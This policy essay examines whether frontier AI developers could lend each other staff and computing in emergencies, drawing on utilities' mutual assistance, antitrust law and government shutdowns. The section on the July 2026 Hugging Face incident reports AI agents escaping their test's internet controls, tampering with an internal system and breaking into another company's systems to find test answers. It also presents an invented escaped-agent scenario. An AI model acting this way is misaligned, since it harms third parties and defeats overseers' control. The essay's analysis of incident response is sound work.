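Utilities that lend crews settle most of the terms before a storm. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have done the same for exchanging information, but apparently not for lending each other staff or equipment. Their main arrangement is a March 2025 agreement among six companies. An incident in July 2026 gave some idea of how companies respond to an AI emergency with only these arrangements in place.

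### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a nonprofit that leading developers launched in July 2023 and still support. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither are the Chinese developers.

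The Forum began with informal warnings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. The members' experts and lawyers then spent about a year working out what the companies could share and how to protect them legally, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories:

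- vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt a model's training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, and who may be behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

Companies may use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as testing their own models or preparing for an incident. Cyber Mutual Assistance has a similar restriction, but AI developers also have to worry that a rival could use the information to improve its products.

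An AI developer loses little by warning competitors about a jailbreak, just as utilities lost little by sharing their Covid-19 guide. Describing what an unreleased model can do is more likely to put the developer at a disadvantage, because competitors would like to know. The examples in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* are mostly things a developer loses little by sharing, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it has not described one in enough detail for outsiders to judge.

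### Sharing is not responding

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, often under time pressure.

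The Forum has good reason to keep sharing between developers separate from reporting to regulators. A near miss may be worth mentioning to other developers even if it doesn't justify a report to a regulator, and companies would mention less if doing so triggered a duty to report. Infrastructure companies had the same worry when they lost the liability protections that came with CIPAC. The Forum also warns that requiring companies to report incidents does not give anyone the capacity to deal with them.

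The 2025 agreement covers information sharing, which can help members write better response plans. The brief leaves the response itself to the affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff. They may bring in outside lawyers, forensic consultants and cybersecurity contractors, and in serious cases they may work with government agencies. The brief does not list other AI developers. Its list may not be exhaustive, but the Forum's members are the companies that would lend help, so the brief would be the obvious place to mention any plan to help each other.

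The electricity industry has the E-ISAC to pass on warnings and Cyber Mutual Assistance to provide experts. AI developers have built something like the E-ISAC.

### Two other kinds of cooperation

Competitors have also worked together against companies that copy their models through distillation. A copy can reach 80 to 90% of the original's performance with far less computing power, according to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced on 6 April 2026 that they were using the Forum to share methods of detecting distillation and information about customers who broke their terms of service, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a business blog post that cites Bloomberg's reporting.

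This is the nearest the developers have come to joint operations against a live problem, and it suggests that they can cooperate closely when they want to. But all three lose sales to cheap copies, and a customer blocked by one company can try the next, so helping costs almost nothing and protects the helper's own revenue. It is weak evidence of what they would do if only one of them were in trouble and the others stood to gain its customers.

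The other kind is joint testing. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. This showed that one developer's researchers can do useful work on a competitor's model, much as a visiting line crew can work on unfamiliar wires. But the two companies had time to arrange the tests, and in an emergency a visiting researcher might need access to an unreleased model, which a developer guards far more closely.

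### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes one promise that goes much further than anything in the utilities' contracts. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

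It is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI published new principles on 26 April 2026 that left it out. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

That conclusion was premature, because the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) required the new company to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, says the company also had to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. In September 2026 the campaign asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still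 committed to the promise and to describe any preparations it had made to keep it. OpenAI has probably neither withdrawn the promise nor shown how it would keep it.

Even if OpenAI kept it, the promise would not work like mutual assistance. It applies when a competitor is about to succeed, whereas a utility asks for crews when it is in trouble. OpenAI would decide whether the other project was safe enough and close enough to success, and no other developer has a duty to help OpenAI in return. The condition is also hard to apply. In July 2026 Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, wrote that many experts thought an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was plausible within two years. If they are right, some competitor may already be close to meeting the condition, and OpenAI has not said how it would tell.

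### Hugging Face, July 2026

The best test so far of how AI companies respond to each other's emergencies began inside OpenAI in July 2026. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, were taking a cybersecurity test when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the test's answers.

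The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | – | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents. Staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | – | Staff find that agents have tampered with an internal system. They rebuild it, and testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break in over a weekend. Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion within days | Does not notice |
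| 16 July | Announces the intrusion, which it has reported to law enforcement. It does not know whose model was responsible | – |
| 17 July | – | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | – | Receives a new alert about its own systems and sees no connection |
| 20 July | Confirms that evidence from the two investigations matches | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacts the company and tells it of the likely link |
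| 21 July | – | Announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and took another week to find out. OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned later activity inside OpenAI. The link to Hugging Face became clear only when the two companies compared evidence. OpenAI accepts in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

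OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch on 17 July, three days before they linked the break-in to OpenAI. OpenAI was asking as a worried customer, and Hugging Face had little reason to suspect it. Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of an OpenAI system by 20 July, but it isn't clear whether they had it on 17 July. If they did, a routine for comparing such evidence might have avoided most of the delay after Hugging Face's announcement, though it could not have prevented the break-in.

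The Forum's agreement was not much use here, because Hugging Face is not a member. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI used the agreement to warn the other members before its announcement. They had reason to want a warning because, according to Not For Private Gain, models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, after the companies accidentally left them in environments that were not isolated.

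### Who came to help

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

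This was a small case of the problem that mutual assistance solves for utilities. The tools existed and their owners would presumably have helped, but nobody had arranged access in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access through its programme for trusted cybersecurity users only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. That is sensible, but a small company may not have the computers to run one.

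Hugging Face also hired outside forensic specialists. OpenAI brought in lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour. These are almost exactly the helpers listed in the Forum's brief. Neither company named another frontier AI developer among those that helped.

Hugging Face and OpenAI may not have needed a mutual assistance arrangement. Hugging Face had the intrusion under control within days, and OpenAI could switch off its own models, though this took longer than one might expect. OpenAI reported shutting down all work with the family of models mainly responsible by 23 July, then found another copy running and shut it down on 29 July. An emergency in which a developer could not find or stop its model would be a much harder test, and no such case is publicly known.

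The incident produced some cooperation afterwards. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report on it, and Fortune (2026) described industry-wide pressure on OpenAI to publish more. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A less forgiving victim might have turned to lawyers first, which would have slowed the exchange of evidence.

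### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow such progress deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

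The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026). Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google, 62 for Meta and 18 for other employers. The total soon passed 1,200 and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

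The signatories mainly argued that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios's headline refers to a standard problem in game theory. As an invented example, suppose two developers each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a continued race at 1. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each developer does one point better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

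A promise to slow down doesn't solve this, because each company gains by breaking it. Experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said the companies therefore wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Utilities seldom have this problem because they serve separate territories.

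The argument is strong for a long industry-wide slowdown but weaker for a short one. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped all work on the model mainly responsible. It also paused some training and testing of another model that was approaching a dangerous level of cyber ability, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. A developer can evidently stop for a while when its own systems are the problem, but it has much less reason to stop when a competitor's are.

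The statement is weaker evidence of what the industry's workforce thinks than the number of signatures suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate that signatories made up about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Senior researchers were better represented. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, supported the statement, but also quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought it understated the danger. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, expected a coordinated slowdown to be difficult, partly because of antitrust law.

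### What no agreement covers

No public agreement seems to oblige one frontier AI developer to send people, computing power or tools to another in an emergency. None seems to set terms for doing so voluntarily, either. The companies may have private understandings, but neither the Forum's brief nor the published accounts of the Hugging Face incident give any sign of them.

| What a company in trouble may need | Utilities | Frontier AI developers |
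|---|---|---|
| Warning of a threat | E-ISAC | The FMF agreement, for six companies |
| Expert staff | Cyber Mutual Assistance, if members agree to help | No known agreement |
| Scarce equipment | STEP, SpareConnect and Grid Assurance | No known agreement on sharing computing power |
| Terms for costs and liability | EEI's principles, for storm crews | No known terms for emergency help |

The companies already provide some of these things to each other as ordinary business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other developers, including competitors. But a customer that suddenly needed far more, for instance to search its systems for a runaway model, would have to negotiate for it like anyone else. No publicly known arrangement gives such a customer priority over the provider's other customers or the provider's own research.

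The developers have no shared plan for slowing down either. In September 2026, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged them to negotiate one that outsiders could verify. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Common standards could make it easier for one company's experts to work on another's systems, as common construction standards do for electric cooperatives. The developers would still have to agree on who could ask for those experts, what they would be allowed to see, and who would pay if they made things worse.

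## Would mutual assistance work among AI developers?

Five features of the electricity industry make it easy for utilities to lend crews. Line workers have similar skills, utilities rarely compete for customers, storms usually hit them at different times, the borrower can repay the lender's costs, and everyone can see when the emergency starts and ends. All five are weaker among AI developers. This matters most when one company's staff would work inside another's systems, and much less for help that takes little effort, such as a warning.

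### What one developer could lend another

The Hugging Face incident suggests four kinds of help that a developer in trouble might want:

- security staff who can trace an intruder or a runaway agent and shut it out;
- spare computing capacity for searching records and running tests;
- tools for testing models and monitoring agents;
- researchers who can help investigate why a model misbehaved.

Published proposals cover parts of this list, mostly for ordinary times. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that developers pool computing capacity for safety work, test each other's models, and tell each other about accidents and near misses. For emergencies, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that a company call on experts it has vetted beforehand. Drawing them from government or independent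 organizations avoids the problem of rivalry.

Hiring a commercial security firm is a serious alternative to borrowing help from competitors. Such a firm can trace an intruder, much as contractors rebuild lines after a storm, and OpenAI hired one in July. Competitors can add experience with the most capable models and tools built for them, and some also have a great deal of computing power.

### How the five features hold up

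| Feature | Utilities | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable skills | A crew can start after a short briefing | Likely for security work, less so for work on the model itself |
| No competition for customers | Separate territories | The same customers |
| Separate disasters | Usual, except in the largest storms | A theft or escape may start at one company, but the same attackers or software flaw can reach others |
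| Payment at cost | Covers most of what the lender loses | Covers wages and computing, but not lost advantage |
| Visible start and end | Everyone can count customers without power | Often neither |

Security staff at different AI companies probably use much of the same commercial software, so they could help at another company fairly quickly. But a researcher investigating a competitor's model would first have to learn how the competitor trained it and how the competitor's internal tools work. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

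Competition is a bigger obstacle. A visiting line worker learns nothing that could help one utility take customers from another, but a researcher who has worked on a competitor's unreleased model will remember what it does well. The host would therefore want to show visitors as little as possible, which would make them less useful.

As in any cyberattack, the companies that could help may also be at risk. Thieves who have copied one developer's model will probably try to copy others, so a sensible developer might keep its best responders at home for the first few days, when the attacked company needs them most.

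Reimbursing an AI developer at cost would leave out much of what it gives up by helping. Most of the work a line crew leaves undone at home can wait two weeks, but an AI developer that lends computers or researchers may delay its next model, and a competitor may release one first. Utilities that receive help can usually recover the bill from their customers with a regulator's approval, but an AI developer has no such regulator.

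The trigger for assistance may be the hardest feature to copy. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether this is an emergency.

Mengesha also cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to prevent a disaster. If the players don't know how much money is needed, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. Developers that disagree about how much danger is too much may likewise wait for each other to act.

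The end of an AI incident is also unclear, because a company can't recover every copy of a stolen model. In July, OpenAI at first missed a running copy of one of its own models.

### Helping a competitor

The condition for helping compares what the helper loses today with what it can expect from the arrangement later. For two utilities with b = 100, c = 5 and p = 0.1, helping paid if d was at least about 0.35. Now suppose that helping a competitor also costs the helper 40 in lost advantage, such as customers it would have won or a delayed product. (All these figures are invented.) Then c is 45, and the arrangement is worth 0.1 × (100 − 45) = 5.5 a year instead of 9.5. The condition becomes

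45 ≤ [d/(1 − d)] × 5.5

so d must be at least about 0.89.

A company that discounts the future at 10% a year has a d of about 0.91, which is barely high enough for it to keep helping. But d also depends on the chance that the arrangement will still exist next year. If there is a 5% chance each year that one developer will get so far ahead that it never needs the others again, d falls to 0.91 × 0.95, or about 0.86, and refusing becomes the better choice. Two utilities would keep helping each other even if the chance of their arrangement ending were 60% each year.

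Many people in AI think a decisive lead is much more likely than 5% a year, because a company whose AI starts improving itself rapidly might win the race outright. This belief also raises c, since a small advantage is worth more when the race is nearly over.

| Case | b | c | p | Lowest d, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two utilities | 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Two AI developers, with 40 in lost advantage | 100 | 45 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
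| The same, but most accidents hit both | 100 | 45 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| The same as the second row, but the borrower pays the helper 40 more | 60 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| The same as the second row, but helping also saves the helper 30 in blame | 100 | 15 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

The solution in the fourth row would be hard to carry out because nobody can measure lost advantage well enough to invoice for it. Paying a rival for customers it did not win could also look like an agreement to divide the market, which courts treat as illegal whatever the reason.

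### The case for trying it

The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so a refusal would be hard to hide. If a developer that refused one competitor also lost the help of the other four, and each partner's help were equally valuable and came in separate accidents, the required d would fall from 0.89 to about 0.62. This estimate is optimistic, because five helpers at the same accident are not worth five times as much as one. But it shows how far a small group whose members all know each other could offset rivalry.

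A bad accident at one company could also hurt the others. Customers may lose trust in AI, and any new law would probably apply to other developers too. In the last row of the table, helping reduces this damage to the helper by 30. If it reduced the damage by more than 45, the helper would be better off immediately, even if it expected nothing in return.

Relying on this has two problems. A developer with a reputation for safety might gain customers from a competitor's accident, at least if the accident stayed small. Each of the five potential helpers would also prefer that one of the others did the work. Mengesha expects companies to spend too little on joint responses because the benefits go to everyone while the company that keeps staff on standby bears the cost.

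Cyber Mutual Assistance is a precedent for agreeing in advance on confidential help with computer systems. It is weaker evidence that rivals would provide that help, because no emergency use of it has been made public and most of its members don't compete with each other.

There is also demand for better preparation. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. Participants ranked sharing information and incident reports second in importance, and coordinated playbooks for incident response third in cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, though outside reviewers checked the recommendations for bias. The rankings support shared plans, a smaller step than lending staff.

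### When joint safety work breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. These include fixing prices, dividing markets and, usually, restricting output. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

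Lending a few security staff after an accident would probably pass the second test. Felstead also sees little danger in companies testing each other's models or sharing incident reports. The risk is higher if they reveal prices or release dates, and much higher if they agree to stop work.

Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Alaga and Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails tests for dangerous abilities, and the other developers then pause work on similar models until the problem is under control. The legal risk depends on how the pause comes about.

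| How developers come to pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause | High, because it may count as restricting output |
| Each promises a shared auditor to pause if anyone's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
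| A law or regulation requires it | None |

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it has a similar problem. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the other project would have to accept its assistance, and the two companies would then have an agreement.

The risk of a lawsuit is real. On 18 September 2026 four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint contains no internal documents and relies on public statements and press reports. It alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

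Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had answered that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs use both statements as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. A court may reject the case, but a company's lawyers will now be more cautious about letting executives discuss a joint response.

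Good motives might do little to defend a safety agreement among AI developers against an antitrust claim. An antitrust expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed to the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers* decision. The engineers had argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, but the court did not accept this as a reason to restrict competition. On that reading, a court could weigh a safety agreement's effects on competition but not the disaster it might prevent.

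### Ways around the problem

Several existing routes might give companies some protection, and Felstead and others have proposed extending them.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act puts joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit antitrust damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Felstead thinks the Act already covers much joint testing. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would have Congress add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review.

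The antitrust protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers assistance with a cyber threat as well as sharing information about one. A developer that sent staff to help another investigate a theft would probably be protected, as long as Congress keeps renewing the law. The law would be less useful if the problem were a model's dangerous abilities rather than an attack on a computer system.

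The Justice Department can also issue a business review letter telling companies how it would respond to a proposed collaboration. The department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they began an inquiry into new ones and took public comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). The free-market think tank CEI asked them to include a safe harbour for AI safety and security work in the new guidelines. But guidance doesn't stop private lawsuits, the kind the AI companies now face.

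Most of the Chamber's experts wanted guidance or review letters without a new exemption. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that goes further, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It comes closest to a legal basis for mutual assistance, because it would exempt "assistance" between companies, including software, hardware, data and personnel. The risks it covers include loss of control over a model, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and theft by countries such as China. The exemption has several conditions:

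- The companies must act in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes.
- A company that receives help must use it for security and have internal controls against other uses.
- Companies that plan to delay or limit a model together must first notify the Justice Department in writing.
- If someone sues, the companies must prove that they met the conditions.

Companies would notify the Justice Department but could go ahead without waiting for its approval. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop them. The notices would also be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never learn why a product was late.

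Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026) presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, and a summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026) lists Google among its supporters. An article in Just Security supports the bill, arguing that companies need to be able to work together at short notice. This is a good argument for settling the law before an emergency, since a review letter is of little use on the first day.

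Schiff and Banks also submitted the exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill, as reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The Congressional Record shows that the Senate let the amendment lie on the table, and the exemption does not seem to have become law.

Opposition has focused on coordinated slowdowns. The Trump administration described the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies could use a joint pause to protect their lead. It applies much less to lending a security team, and Congress could exempt emergency assistance without exempting pauses. The Schiff–Banks bill covers both,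 which probably makes it harder to pass.

### An escaped agent

The following scenario is invented, but OpenAI's agents did break into another company's systems in 2026. Simon (2026) examines that incident in *The Crowd in the Machine*.

Developer A discovers that copies of its agent are running on rented computers outside its control. It doesn't know which of its own 600 systems the copies have entered. Its 20 security staff can each check five systems a day, so the search will take six days.

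Two competitors offer ten people each. On the first day, five of A's staff brief the visitors while the other 15 check 75 systems. From then on, the visitors work at half speed because the systems are new to them. Together the two teams check 150 systems a day and finish the remaining 525 in three and a half days, so the search takes four and a half days instead of six. Doubling the team saves a quarter of the time, while doubling the number of line crews after a storm would save about half.

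Less demanding help might achieve more. A could describe the agents' behaviour to the other developers, which would protect themselves by searching their own systems for signs of it. The companies that own the rented computers could shut off the agents' accounts. A competitor could lend a monitoring tool that runs on A's computers, so that the competitor's employees wouldn't see A's records. Visiting researchers would be most useful later, if A couldn't work out why its agents had escaped.

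If thieves had copied the model instead, borrowed staff could find out how the thieves got in but couldn't get the model back. The other developers would mainly need to know what the model could do, to prepare for attacks that used it, but that is the information A would least want its competitors to have.

### A minimum agreement

The agreement below is also an illustration, not a published proposal. It is based on the terms utilities use for line crews and takes its secrecy clause from Cyber Mutual Assistance.

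| Clause | Utilities' terms | Possible terms for AI developers | Does the clause carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to help | The responding company decides | The same, but members must warn each other of shared dangers | Yes, with the added duty |
| Payment | The requesting company pays all costs | Wages, travel and computing at cost | Partly, because lost advantage goes unpaid |
| Liability | The requesting company pays, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | The same, up to a fixed limit | Partly |
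| Control of the work | The host gives the instructions | The host also chooses what visitors see | Yes |
| Recall | At any time | At any time | Yes |
| Secrecy | Ten years for cyber help | Ten years, and visitors stay off competing products for six months | Only in this stricter form |
| Trigger | A company asks, usually because of a forecast or outages | A company asks, after a theft or escape that fits an agreed description | Weakly |
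| End | Crews generally leave within 14 days | Staff leave within 14 days unless both companies agree to extend | As a time limit only |

The liability clause is likely to cause the most trouble. A requesting utility can usually afford to pay for a borrowed crew's mistake. But if a borrowed researcher makes a mistake that lets an AI agent into a hospital's systems, the damage might exceed any liability limit the companies had agreed on, and patients could sue the company that lent the researcher regardless of the contract. That company might want insurance or legal protection before sending anyone.

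The rule that bars visitors from working on competing products protects the host but deprives the helper of some of its best people for six months. Developers could reduce that loss by sending security staff, who do little product work, and by asking independent organizations to supply the researchers.

The agreement deliberately contains no promise to pause. A pause would raise the hardest antitrust questions, and it could cost the helper far more than 40. Developers that couldn't agree to pause could still agree to exchange warnings and pay for each other's help.

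The trigger is vague and needs to be clarified before an emergency. Mengesha's proposed "Scenario Response Registry" might help. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each file plans describing what they would do in a given scenario, at what point, and with what resources. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, and a company that failed to act on its plan could forfeit a bond. A developer that had read its competitors' plans for an escaped agent would at least know whom to call and what they were prepared to send.

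## Who should lead in an AI emergency, the companies or the government?

Rival developers could warn each other and lend each other staff without agreeing to shut anything down. But an AI emergency may require someone to shut down a model that its owner wants to keep running. Competitors are badly placed to make that decision about each other, because they may gain customers when a rival's model goes offline. The US government made such a decision in June 2026 without a settled procedure.

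There are broadly three ways to organise such decisions. Chief executives could form a council that works with senior officials, as utilities do in the ESCC. A regulator could enforce binding rules, alone or through an industry body it supervises. Or officials could give orders case by case, as the Energy Secretary does under Section 202(c).

### Restoring a service and stopping one

After a hurricane, the utility, its customers, its neighbours and the government all want the power back on, so the ESCC can be useful without any authority over its members. It mostly deals with obstacles, such as closed roads, that no participant gains by leaving in place.

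When a company shuts down an AI system, it loses revenue, its customers lose a service, and its competitors gain some of those customers. The electricity sector also faces decisions that harm some people and benefit others, as when some homes must lose power to save the rest of the network. Reliability coordinators, not the ESCC, make those decisions under binding rules.

An invented example shows why neither the owner of an AI model nor its competitors should make the final decision. Suppose a developer learns that one of its models may be dangerous. If it stops the model for a month, the developer will lose 50, its competitors will gain 30 in new business and customers will lose 20 through inconvenience, for a net loss of 40. If the model is dangerous and keeps running, it will do 1,000 of harm. The developer would bear 200 of that and its competitors 100, through lost trust and tighter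 laws, and the public would bear the other 700.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected harm if it keeps running | Best for everyone together | Best for the developer | Best for its competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | Keep running | Keep running | Stop |
| 10% | 100 | Stop | Keep running | Stop |
| 30% | 300 | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Stopping is worthwhile overall once the chance that the model is dangerous passes 4%. The developer prefers to stop only above 25%, because it bears a fifth of the harm. Its competitors always prefer a stop, since they gain 30 even if the model is harmless. The developer would therefore wait too long if the decision were its own, while its competitors would stop models that are probably fine.

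Real companies are less selfish than this. OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, apparently without being ordered to. But by then it knew they were dangerous, which is the case in the bottom row of the table. The hard cases are in the middle row, where the evidence is weak and stopping is expensive.

Grid operators also have better evidence, because they can compare the load on a transmission line with a limit that engineers set beforehand. AI developers have no agreed measure of when a model is too dangerous to run, so anyone with the power to stop a model would also need a rule for when to do so.

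### The June 2026 restrictions

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let national security agencies examine their most cyber-capable models before release. The 30-day review was voluntary, and the order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A month earlier, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to pre-release security tests run by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

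By mid-June the government had turned to a stronger tool, export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. The controls were aimed at foreign nationals, and Anthropic presumably could not reliably tell which of its users they covered.

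The government next delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over fears about cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, and OpenAI made significant changes to the Sol version at officials' request before releasing it. Both companies objected that the measures were excessive for the problems officials had identified. The government later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

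Judging by these cases, the government can get a frontier model switched off within days of its release, but improvising has limits. Export controls restrict who may use a technology, so they would be an awkward way to deal with a model that was dangerous when Americans used it. The restrictions also ended in private talks, so a third developer couldn't learn from them what would get its own model restricted.

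A shutdown also harms people who depend on the model. The Anthropic restrictions increased concern abroad about an American "kill switch" for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Days later, at the G7 summit in France, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked governments to form an American-led coalition on AI standards. Other countries may be slower to rely on American rules if Washington can cut off their access without explaining why.

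In February 2026 the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its Claude models and raised the possibility of an order under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk instead. The threat was at least plausible because the Act's priority orders can make a supplier deliver, but they are poorly suited to making a company stop.

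### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

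1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

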